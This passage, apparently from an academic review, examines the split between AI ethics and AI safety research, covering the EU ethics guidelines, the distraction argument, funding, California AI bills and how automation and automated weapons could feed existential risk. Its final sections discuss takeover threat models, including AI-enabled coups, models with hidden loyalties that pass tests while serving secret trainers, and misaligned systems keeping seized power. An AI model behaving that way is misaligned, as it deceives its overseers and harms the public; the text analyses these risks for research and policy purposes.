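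The subjects also draw on different moral theories. Suppose an insurer automates its claims office. A thousand customers each save $100 a year, and one clerk loses a salary of $50,000. The gains exceed the loss by $50,000, which favours the change if only the total matters. But most debates about work draw on theories of distributive justice, in which it matters who bears the loss. John Rawls argued that inequalities are just only if they benefit the people who are worst off. On that view, a net gain isn't enough to justify the change, especially if the customers are rich and nobody compensates the clerk.

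Just war theory and humanitarian law, which dominate the debate about weapons, restrict such sums more strictly. An attacker may not target civilians, however useful their deaths would be. Even an attack on a military target is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. People debating long-term risk more often use expected value, which counts a 1% chance of extinction as 80 million expected deaths. Many people who study present injustice object to giving such a small chance more weight than a certain harm.

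These theories don't match the three subjects perfectly. Ronald Arkin's defence of armed robots rests partly on lives saved, and the complaint that a few companies impose a risk of extinction on everyone is about consent. Moral theory may also explain less of the quarrel between ethics and safety than it seems. Bristow and colleagues suggest that the quarrel stems partly from a factual disagreement about how likely people are to build autonomous AI that they can't control. Safety researchers generally think such AI will become possible if progress continues, while ethics researchers tend to put the chance for the foreseeable future near zero. Many disputes about urgency, money and regulation follow from this disagreement. This fits the podcast study by Koçak and colleagues, in which beliefs about causes and forecasts mattered more than values.

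Personal hostility makes all of this worse. Bristow and colleagues withheld some references to protect individuals and decided not to name the people who commented on their drafts, precautions that few subjects in computer science require.

### How the early joint documents came apart

In January 2015, people concerned about work, weapons and long-term risk signed the same open letter, in which the Future of Life Institute called for research to make AI robust and beneficial. The thousands of signatories included the physicist Stephen Hawking. The accompanying research priorities, written by Stuart Russell, Daniel Dewey and Max Tegmark, covered unemployment, inequality, autonomous weapons and the control of machines more capable than people. But they put jobs and weapons under short-term priorities and self-improving AI under long-term ones, so the division was there from the start. Six months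 later, many of the same people signed a separate letter against autonomous weapons.

The Asilomar principles followed in 2017, after a conference in California. The organisers kept only statements that at least 90% of the participants supported, which left 23. The principles include sharing AI's economic benefits widely, avoiding an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, and planning for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact.

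Such a high threshold favours wording that everyone can interpret in their own way. A government can agree to avoid an arms race without giving up any weapons, and a company can endorse shared prosperity without paying to retrain anyone. The principles also did not address conflicts between these goals. They listed subjects that important people agreed to care about, and afterwards each group went back to its own subject.

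The European Union's attempt is better documented. In June 2018 the European Commission appointed 52 experts from companies, universities and civil society to write ethics guidelines for AI. An early draft listed "red lines", uses of AI that should not happen in the EU. The group started to weaken the text before the public consultation began. In the draft it published for comment that December, the "red lines" had become "critical concerns". *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, noted the change at the time by comparing the published draft with a leaked one.

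AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, the December text, listed five concerns:

- identifying people without their consent;
- AI systems that pose as human;
- scoring citizens on a large scale;
- lethal autonomous weapons;
- longer-term concerns, including artificial consciousness and AI that improves itself without supervision.

Job loss was not among them. On weapons, the group warned of an uncontrollable arms race but added that such weapons might reduce harm to civilians. On the longer term, it argued that even very unlikely scenarios deserve attention if the harm could be very large. It admitted that its members disagreed on how serious these concerns were.

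The final guidelines, published in April 2019, still listed autonomous weapons as a critical concern. The passage on the longer term was now a short call for regular assessment. A footnote mentioned general AI and superintelligence and said that many members considered them unrealistic. Klöver and Fanta slightly exaggerate when they write in *No red lines* that the long-term section disappeared completely.

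Their article does give the fullest account of how the changes came about. One of its main sources is Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group. He had already put weapons and distant risks in a single set of recommendations in *Should we fear* (2018). The group asked him and Urs Bergmann, of the online retailer Zalando, to define the red lines. They held workshops and proposed several, including one on research into autonomous weapons. Metzinger says industry representatives then pressed to have the term "red lines" removed from the whole document. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, gave a similar account. By Klöver and Fanta's count, 23 of the 52 experts came from companies and only four were specialists in ethics.

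But industry doesn't seem to have caused the cut to the long-term section. Klöver and Fanta report that the ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi threatened to leave the group if the section stayed. Dignum is also one of the three authors who criticised the UN panel in 2026 for treating the OpenAI breach as misalignment, so this disagreement has lasted at least seven years.

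In *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer who coordinated the group that wrote the guidelines, recalls that its members argued about general AI until the last hour of their last meeting. Their opinions on such points often did not depend on whether they came from industry, academia or civil society. The more than 500 public comments on the draft were just as divided. By Smuha's account, most members accepted that long-term risks were worth assessing, but they disagreed about whether those risks included general AI and artificial moral agents.

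Neither Smuha nor Metzinger is a neutral source, since Smuha was defending a process she had helped to run and Metzinger had lost an argument. Häggström (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, shared Metzinger's disappointment, but had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group rejected. Still, the accounts are mostly compatible. Companies had reason to resist absolute prohibitions on any subject, and scholars sincerely disagreed about which future risks were real.

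The loss of the red lines mattered less because the guidelines weren't legally binding. The final text also states that work on a system should not proceed in a given form if no ethically acceptable trade-off exists. Metzinger (2019), in *AI at the service of society*, slides for a European Parliament event that March, acknowledged that such situations can arise, but complained that no non-negotiable red lines remained. A red line forbids a use in advance, whereas the trade-off rule lets a weapons maker judge whether its own product is acceptable. Even so, Metzinger considered the guidelines the best in the world, according to extracts from his newspaper article reproduced in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*.

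The group worked by consensus, so it was hard to keep anything that a determined minority opposed. This helped companies resist the red lines and ethicists resist the section on superintelligence. A joint document written this way can mention every subject, but it will probably be weakest where its authors disagree most.

### The case for specialisation

Perhaps these documents failed because the subjects don't belong together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour more bridging, but they list several advantages of staying apart. Researchers can avoid divisive arguments, protect their funding from political fights and pursue independent ideas without having to force them into a compromise. The intellectual case for specialisation has four premises:

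1. Work, weapons and long-term risk require different knowledge.
2. People who concentrate on one of them do better research.
3. Separate communities catch mistakes that a single community would miss.
4. Work on one risk seldom affects another, or somebody deals with the effects when it does.

If all four are true, most researchers should stay in their own field and no one needs to worry about the gaps.

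An arms negotiator and a labour inspector need different knowledge. The knowledge needed for technical work in AI ethics and AI safety overlaps more, because both fields study the same models and use many of the same methods to explain the models' decisions.

Some evidence suggests that specializing helps, or at least that researchers who cross the divide do less technical work. None of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's 59 bridging papers offers a method for making systems robust against attack, compared with 20% of the disengaged papers. Papers outside the disengaged group are also less likely to offer a technique for reducing discrimination, though they are more likely to mention it as a risk. Both of these differences may be due to chance. If every researcher wrote about the relationship between the fields, technical work might be neglected. But these counts of topics don't measure quality, so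 they can't show that specialists' work is better.

A good example supports the argument about mistakes. Ethics researchers have found that many benchmarks lack a clear definition of what they measure. Safety researchers have found that a probe meant to detect whether a model treats a sentence as true may only detect whether the sentence contains a "not". Both groups concluded that tests of AI often fail to measure what they are supposed to, and because they had different reasons for looking, this is more convincing than one group reaching the conclusion twice. But it helps only if someone compares the results, and most papers in each field never mention the other field. Otherwise, researchers may spend years rediscovering what others already know.

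The last premise is the weakest. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite a finding that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model against marginalized groups. They also cite a proof that it is harder to make a learning system both robust and private than to make it only one of these. In the first case, a safety team could meet its target while creating a problem that only an ethics audit would reveal. Both conflicts are between neighbouring fields that study the same models. Nobody has looked as systematically for conflicts that involve weapons or employment, so their absence from the literature is poor evidence that they don't exist.

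It is also unclear who should deal with such effects. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found only six papers outside the disengaged group on the dangers of many AI systems acting together, such as collusion or shared faults. Both fields have reason to worry about these dangers. Safety researchers know that well-behaved agents can produce bad results together, and ethics researchers know that a flaw in one popular model can harm people through every product built on it.

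Bristow and colleagues propose a single institution with separate teams for separate concerns. This would keep the benefits of specialisation and make someone responsible for what happens between the teams, without requiring everyone to become a generalist. A network in which a few people connect large groups of specialists may work well, as long as those few have the time and authority to act on what they learn.

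No one knows how many researchers are needed to study how work on one risk affects the others. The 131 papers that score high on integration are under 4% of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's total, and they connect only two of the communities. Most researchers have good reason to specialise in one risk, but that doesn't justify having almost nobody study these effects.

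## Whether concern about one risk crowds out another

Much of the bitterness between AI ethics and AI safety comes from critics' complaint that warnings of extinction take attention, money and lawmakers' time away from people whom AI is already harming. If the critics are right, a joint agenda could leave those people worse off, because work on long-term risk would leave less time for helping them.

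### The distraction argument and its mirror

Kate Crawford made this complaint in 2016, but it became widely known in 2023 through replies to two public statements. Three days after the Future of Life Institute published its pause letter, Gebru, Bender and colleagues (2023) objected in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* that the letter addressed none of the harms already under way, which they listed as worker exploitation, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media.

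In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 signatories, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, replied that other risks from AI were as important and much more urgent. They suspected that most signatories thought runaway AI was some way off and would need a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. That was a reasonable guess in 2023, but AI has improved so quickly since then that it is a weak basis for setting priorities now. They also argued that a society that won't deal with present harms has little reason to trust itself with later ones, and this argument doesn't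 depend on when runaway AI might arrive.

The argument behind these replies has roughly this form:

1. Public attention, money and legislative time are limited.
2. Talk of extinction draws on the same supply as talk of present harms.
3. What it takes would otherwise have gone to people whom AI is harming now.
4. Therefore those people lose remedies that they would have had.

The argument needs the third step, which people often leave out. If a donor stops buying malaria nets to pay for AI safety research, people at risk of malaria lose out, but victims of biased software are no worse off. Critics fear that fairness will have to wait until someone has dealt with the speculative risks, an outcome Roytburg and Miller call "deferred justice."

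The same argument is also made with the risks swapped. Bristow and colleagues report that some safety researchers worry that working only on present algorithmic harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. In the podcast arguments that Koçak and colleagues collected, six speakers said that complacency and denial were delaying AI safety, and only one said that speculation was obscuring present harms. These numbers come from a single podcast, but they show that each side thinks it is the neglected one.

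*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) tests a more detailed version of the distraction argument and finds it largely unsupported. Critics say, for example, that talk of extinction increases investment in AI. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold from 2022 to 2023, to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both the investment and the worry about extinction. They accept that there are some trade-offs. For instance, removing biased or toxic material from training data may be a priority for someone worried about discrimination but nearly useless to someone worried about rogue AI. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so critics may not accept the paper as neutral.

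The argument could be true of public concern and false of money or legislation, so each needs its own evidence.

### Public concern

The best evidence on public concern comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They ran three online survey experiments in 2024 with 10,800 different participants: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They assigned participants to one of four groups. One group read about existential risks, one about immediate risks, one about the benefits of AI, and one read nothing. The reading consisted of five news headlines with short introductions. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

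Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table compares people who read the existential headlines with people who read none. The adjusted p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, corrected for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested.

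| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
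| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm. Of the seven results on immediate harm, only the 0.42-point fall in May fits the distraction argument. That fall narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 threshold, and it didn't recur in the larger June study. The June p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a small fall but not with one as large as May's. A simple average of the two studies gives a fall of about 0.15 points on a ten-point scale. Even if that fall is real, it's hard to see how it would prevent anyone from getting a remedy.

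In every group, people also thought that AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that the immediate harms were more likely. People who had read about existential risks still counted bias, misinformation and job losses among their main concerns.

The design has limits. Participants read five headlines once and answered immediately, whereas the distraction argument is about years of coverage. They also rated each harm separately, so they could give every harm a ten, but distraction happens when people have to choose between harms. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank harms and to support a petition, but they based their test of the distraction argument on the ratings. Another group read only about immediate risks, which could have tested whether attention to those risks distracts from existential ones, but the article reports effects only for the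 existential headlines.

Above all, the participants were members of the public, not people deciding which grant to approve, which story to print or which bill to schedule. A funder or committee chair has a fixed budget or calendar and may respond to a fashionable topic quite differently. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but not as evidence about what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. In a University of Zurich news release, Hoes put the finding more cautiously than the article's title does, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present ones.

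No later experiment seems to have repeated the test. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed an audience at a Harvard book talk, but its aim was to find out how the event changed people's views of existential risk itself. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes Hoes and Gilardi's result as support for a general rule that claims of distraction should be presumed false. That rule is too broad to draw from three surveys, though the February result suggests that alarm about one danger can spread to another.

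News coverage also gives the distraction argument little support. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used a language model to classify the harms mentioned in 16,312 English-language articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Existential risks appeared in 7.24% of them. Economic risks, including job loss, appeared in about 25%, privacy problems in 13.6%, and discrimination and bias in 13.0%. Environmental harms appeared in only 1.86%, so at least one present harm received less coverage than existential risks.

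These percentages combine almost three years of stories, so they can't show whether stories about bias became rarer in the weeks after the extinction statement. The classification was also rough. The model scored only 0.60 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy when tested on a sample that people had coded. But even a large error would not turn 7% into a dominant theme.

If attention is scarce, these figures fit the mirror argument better, since present harms get most of it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who campaign for public action on AI risk, including the risk of extinction, reached a similar conclusion in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. In October 2025 they tested 18 campaign messages on 1,063 Americans. Each person saw fifteen sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children.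 Messages about existential risk came last, behind those about weapons of mass destruction, inequality and mental health.

This method forces people to choose between worries, so it shows which one they choose but not whether one weakens the other. Two other findings from Trippenbach and colleagues are more relevant. In a survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI as a less important problem than war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. Extinction and biased software may therefore compete for attention with other news more than with each other. Google searches for "AI regulation" also stayed near zero through the pause letter and the extinction statement, and rose only in August 2025, after reports of suicides linked to chatbots. In that case, a present harm increased interest in regulating AI generally.

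Trippenbach and colleagues recommend using this effect by campaigning on jobs and children to build demand for measures against AI risks as a whole. This may work, but voters angry about chatbots' effects on children may be satisfied with age checks, which would do nothing about loss of control.

The distraction argument is weakest on public concern. The experiments showed no consistent loss of concern, and neither the news figures nor the campaign tests suggest that extinction dominates what people hear or care about.

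### Money and people

The imbalance in charitable funding is easier to document. Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025, according to Manifund, a grant-making platform. *AI safety funder bulletin* reports that Longview, which advises donors, directed over $60 million that year, more than twice what it directed in 2024.

For comparison, the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* (2025) announced a joint programme by ten foundations, including Ford and MacArthur, covering work, democracy, education and the arts, among other subjects. The money is spread over five years, or about $100 million a year. A single AI safety funder therefore committed about three and a half times as much in one year as the ten foundations together plan to give each year through this programme.

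The comparison understates funding for AI ethics, because those foundations also make other grants and taxpayers fund labour inspectors and discrimination lawyers. More importantly, a gap in funding doesn't show that one cause took money from the other. Coefficient Giving's donors came to AI through effective altruism, which also funds global health. When the organisation invests in AI or biosecurity companies, it gives its shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Without AI safety, much of this money would probably have gone to work on malaria or pandemics, and little to audits of hiring software. The ten foundations started their programme two years after extinction risk became a mainstream topic, though they might have started sooner or given more if it hadn't.

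Competition for people is more plausible. Both fields recruit from the same computer science departments, and a doctoral student who spends five years studying deceptive models can't spend those years studying wage theft by algorithm. Bristow and colleagues record a complaint from AI ethics that the safety camp has been better at attracting students and placing sympathisers in influential jobs. They also record that companies punished some employees for raising ethical problems, and that some of the same companies now invest in safety, or at least claim to care about it. That would be the most direct kind of displacement, because it would happen within a single employer's budget, but nobody has counted the cases. Safety researchers dispute that the imbalance in resources exists.

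Experts' priorities do not suggest that concern about extinction dominates the field. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 specialists chose the three areas of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, picked by 26.8% of them. Between 21% and 24% picked each of the concentration of power, disinformation, the loss of a shared reality and dangerous capabilities.

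Critics are right that AI safety has more charitable money than AI ethics, but they haven't shown that the money would otherwise have gone to AI ethics. Their claim that AI safety also draws talent away from AI ethics could well be true, and it would be easy to study by following graduates' careers.

### Two bills in California

Legislation is the hardest test of whether concern about one risk crowds out another, because legislatures have limited time. In September 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the developers of the largest AI models to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Two weeks later he vetoed SB 7, the "No Robo Bosses Act". According to Bloomberg Government's *California Governor Vetoes Bill on AI Use in Worker Discipline* (2025), the bill would have stopped businesses from relying solely on automated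 systems to discipline or fire people. It would also have banned using such systems to punish workers for unionizing or to infer their religion.

This looks like exactly what critics had predicted. A law against hypothetical catastrophes passed, and workers facing dismissal by software got nothing.

Newsom's reported reasons for vetoing SB 7 were its burden on businesses and its overlap with other rules. HR Dive, a trade publication, reports that Newsom said he shared the concern about unregulated decisions by AI but objected that the bill imposed "unfocused notification requirements" on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools". Fisher Phillips' *California Governor Vetoes No Robo Bosses Act*, a law firm's note to employers, explains that companies would have had to disclose their use of even basic scheduling software. Mintz's *Newsom Nixes No Robo Bosses Act* (2025) reports that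 he also thought forthcoming rules from the state's privacy agency already covered part of the problem. In these accounts, the only thing that crowded out SB 7 was another measure against the same kind of harm.

Both chambers had passed both bills, so legislative time wasn't the obstacle either. The bills differed more in who would have to pay. SB 53 applies to a handful of AI developers, while SB 7 would have affected employers across the state. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber, 2025) welcomed the veto on behalf of what it called a "broad, diverse coalition" of opponents.

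The year before, the results were reversed. Swoboda and colleagues recount that in 2024 Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, SB 1047. He feared it would burden the state's AI companies, and objected that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that might be just as disruptive. The second objection resembles the mirror argument, because he used one set of risks as a reason to reject a bill about another. The 2024 result is hard to explain if talk of extinction decides which AI bills become law. Opposition from business explains both years better, since SB 1047 would have exposed AI companies to lawsuits, whereas SB 53 mostly requires them to disclose information.

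This doesn't entirely rule out crowding out. A governor who has just signed one AI law may feel freer to refuse the next, and would be unlikely to say so in a veto message. Two pairs of bills before one governor also can't show what happens in other legislatures. Better evidence of crowding out would be a narrow bill on automated dismissal, with no organised opposition, that died because its sponsors had used up their time and political favours on catastrophic risk. The California bills aren't such a case, because they seem to have been separate bills with different opponents.

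### Regulatory capture

Some critics also worry that AI companies encourage talk of extinction because it leads to rules that suit them. Political scientists call it regulatory capture when an industry shapes its own regulation to its advantage. Lazar and colleagues wrote that the executives who signed the extinction statement had proposed rules that would "further cement their power". Two weeks before the statement, Altman had suggested to a US Senate committee that the government license the most capable models. A licence that cost $10 million a year to comply with would be a minor expense for OpenAI but could put a small competitor out of business.

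Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, suspect that companies would prefer no binding rules at all. They point to the voluntary commitments that AI executives made to President Biden in the summer of 2023, which they call toothless. In their view, the commitments hinted at a theoretical apocalypse instead of stressing real harms such as wage theft by management software.

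Swoboda and colleagues reply that the signatories included many academics with nothing to sell, and that powerful industries usually play down the dangers of their products, as tobacco companies did. They add that scaring the public would be a risky way to avoid regulation, because frightened people tend to demand more of it. These are good reasons to doubt that the whole debate is a corporate scheme, though a company can sincerely believe in a danger and still lobby for the version of a rule that hurts its rivals most.

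OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed California's SB 1047, which is hard to explain if they wanted regulation of catastrophic risk as a way to avoid other regulation. But California later passed a milder law, which Anthropic endorsed. This fits a weaker form of capture, in which companies resist strict rules and then help shape milder ones.

The capture argument is therefore partly plausible, and what companies ask for in private deserves a closer look. But the argument doesn't depend on distraction. Companies could write weak rules on catastrophic risk without taking anything from workers. Business groups can also block rules on present harms without mentioning extinction; the employers who opposed SB 7, for example, complained about paperwork.

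## How one risk can raise another

The main argument for treating jobs, weapons and catastrophic risk together is that they affect one another, so a measure that addresses one also changes another. Economists call such a side effect a spillover, and it can be good or bad. Even if concern about extinction takes nothing away from workers, that alone is no reason to deal with both problems together, because they could still have little to do with each other.

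Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh made an early version of this argument in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), which called it a mistake to see the two sets of issues as disconnected. They argued that people concerned with long-term risk have reason to follow work on present issues, because the research directions, policies and collaborations people choose now could significantly affect long-term outcomes. People who work on present harms could also use the forecasts and contingency plans of those who study long-term risk.

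Companies' safety frameworks show how an early choice can have lasting effects. Anthropic voluntarily adopted its first in September 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, such frameworks have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. If the companies had started with a different practice, legislators might have built on that instead.

However, this example only connects early rules on advanced AI with later ones. The argument still has to explain how automating jobs or using AI in weapons could raise the risk of extinction.

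### Decisive and accumulative risk

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later helped measure the gap between ethics and safety papers, distinguishes two ways AI could cause an existential catastrophe.

A decisive risk is the risk of one abrupt, overwhelming event. The usual example is Bostrom's thought experiment in which a superhuman AI with the goal of making paperclips seizes the world's resources and kills the people who might switch it off. An accumulative risk builds up from smaller harms. These gradually weaken the markets, institutions and trust that a society needs to recover from trouble, until a shock causes an irreversible collapse. Kasirzadeh compares this to climate change, in which each emission seems minor.

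A biased loan program could be a small part of the cause of extinction if some existential risk is accumulative, but it would have almost nothing to do with it if all such risk were decisive.

Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes to pay for it. Deepfakes have made rational public debate nearly impossible, and governments use AI to watch their citizens. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

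A scenario isn't evidence, and the attack in this one would be a disaster in any society. The earlier harms matter if they turn a disaster that people would have recovered from into one that they can't. So the risk has two parts:

*risk of permanent collapse = chance of a large shock × chance of failing to recover from it*

How much a jobs policy reduces long-term risk can depend on progress in arms control. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a large shock this century is 10% and that a healthy society would have a 1% chance of failing to recover from it. The risk of permanent collapse is then 0.1%. If mass unemployment and distrust raise the chance of failure to 5%, the risk rises to 0.5%, and repairing that social damage would cut it by 0.4 percentage points. If an arms agreement had already halved the chance of a shock, the same repair would cut the risk by only 0.2 points.

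One objection is that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that past civilisations were much less connected, and points to how quickly Covid-19 disrupted economies around the world. The pandemic shows that disruption can spread fast, but most economies recovered within a few years, so it is weak evidence that a collapse could be irreversible.

Another objection is that nobody can track the combined effect of so many small harms. Kasirzadeh sees this complexity as a reason to build better monitoring, but admits that researchers don't yet know how the feedback loops interact or which warning signs would show that a threshold is near. Job losses and distrust could therefore plausibly add to existential risk, but no one can yet estimate how much.

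### Automation and bargaining power

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe that needs no sudden shock and no rebellion by machines. In their account, people lose influence over society because society stops needing them. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
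2. AI takes over more and more of this work.
3. Competition pushes even reluctant companies and governments to use it, because those that refuse fall behind.
4. Governments and companies that need people less have less reason to give them what they want.
5. The losses reinforce one another, for example when companies use their profits from automation to lobby for more of it.
6. Eventually people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and have no way to regain that power.

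The most unusual idea, in the first premise, is that a government's dependence on its citizens may do even more than elections to keep it responsive. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that states became more responsive because they relied on their citizens for taxes and military service. Similarly, a strike works only if the employer needs the strikers. Companies have relied on workers as customers too. Labour's share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for over a century, so companies have mostly sold to people who earned their money by working.

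The argument's best evidence for the fourth step comes from "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing their citizens. These governments can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army, and citizens who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics. AI profits could have the same effect as oil revenue.

The comparison is useful but not conclusive. Norway was already a stable democracy when oil companies made their first big find there in 1969, and it has remained one, so institutions that exist before the money arrives may survive it. Politicians also court retired people, who do little paid work, because they vote. But pensioners are a minority that most workers expect to join one day, and no democracy has had a population that mostly lived on state payments.

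The second step is still mostly a forecast, though AI companies are furthest along. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that by mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every human workday. Several teams had stopped holding office hours to help colleagues with problems because agents now handled much of that work. But OpenAI still depends on its staff, although for different things than before. People still set the research priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

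Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. In the milder one, people stay comfortable, perhaps richer than today, but have less and less say in how the economy develops. In the severe one, they can't afford basic necessities, because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) turns a similar scenario into a flowchart, from job loss to people being unable to meet their basic needs. It concludes that much of the risk management would have to consist of managing AI's integration into society and meeting people's needs. On this view, labour policy is part of preventing an existential catastrophe. The flowchart adds no independent evidence, though, because it is based on a scenario that others had already described.

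The state could make up for lost wages by taxing AI profits and paying everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues warn that this could shift the problem from the economy to the state. Citizens would depend on the government for their income, while the government would depend less on their taxes. A labour ministry could therefore do its job of preventing poverty and still weaken citizens' influence over the government. The form of the payment might matter a great deal, because shares in AI companies that people own outright would be harder for a minister to take away than a monthly benefit.

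The best objection is that people would resist. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, describes only feedback that makes matters worse. He points to a long history of resistance, from the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are highly skilled, which may help them organise. The European Union may also absorb the shock better than the United States because it has a stronger tradition of workers' rights and social security.

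Jedlička slightly overstates the omission. Kulveit and colleagues ask why people wouldn't notice what was happening and stop it, and Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulative risk allows for temporary recoveries. Jedlička also concedes that the direct impact of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Resistance is not necessarily reassuring either, because the serious social conflict he expects could itself weaken a society. But his objection makes the last step much less certain, because a global and permanent loss of power would require people to fail to reverse it in every major country, under very different laws and governments.

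Resistance also has to remain possible. A strike can't stop a factory that runs without workers, but people can still protest in the street, and a government that wants to stop them needs other people to do it.

### Soldiers who can refuse

In August 1991 hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power, and members of the KGB's elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament. The coup collapsed within days. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, and the government imprisoned him and sent in the army anyway. But any leader who plans to use force against the public has to consider that some soldiers may not obey.

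Kulveit and colleagues describe two ways in which relying on people for its security forces restrains a government. The government can't do too much harm to those forces, or to the part of the population they come from, without risking its own overthrow. Individual soldiers and police officers can also refuse particular orders. Automated weapons and surveillance weaken both restraints.

Several works from 2025 apply this reasoning to coups. Until now, a small group that wanted to take over a country has needed many people to fight and administer for it, any of whom might refuse or inform on it. AI could do this work instead. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a hypothetical dictator whose police and army consist of drones and robots designed for total loyalty. It adds that the danger could come from employees of the companies that build such an army, or from a foreign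 enemy. Someone who hacks an automated army may gain control of it, whereas in other forms of war an attacker can usually only disable the opponent's forces.

The plotters might not need to belong to a government. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) is about models that companies use internally before, or without, releasing them. Governments know little about these models, so plotters with privileged or stolen access could prepare in secret. In another 2025 report, on AI-enabled coups, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar warned of systems with hidden loyalties, which would behave normally in tests but serve whoever had secretly trained them.

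Office automation contributes to the same danger. A purge needs clerks to draw up lists and officials to sign warrants, and they can delay, leak or refuse just as soldiers can. A ministry that automates this work to save money leaves fewer people who can obstruct a purge, even if nobody there has considered the risk of a coup.

A coup of this kind could also make it easier for AI systems to take power for themselves. A participant in *AI-enabled coups*, an online discussion, argues that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems to seize power and couldn't easily use people to keep those systems in check. If the systems were misaligned, they might keep the power they had seized.

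This risk is still theoretical, since nobody has carried out such a coup and today's armies still need people to repair vehicles, move fuel and command units. The historical cases show that refusal can matter, but not how much protection it gives in general.

The strongest reply to the argument is that machines could also refuse orders. A conscript may fire on a crowd because he fears his officer, but a well-designed system could reject every order to attack civilians, and nobody could frighten or bribe it. If designers made this work, automated forces might make coups harder.

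Whether a model would refuse to help with a coup would depend on who wrote its rules for refusal and who could change them. A model that refused only unlawful orders would meet the Pentagon's demand that it be usable for "all lawful purposes". But in a coup, the leader's lawyers might declare the orders lawful, and the leader might also control the office that updates the software.

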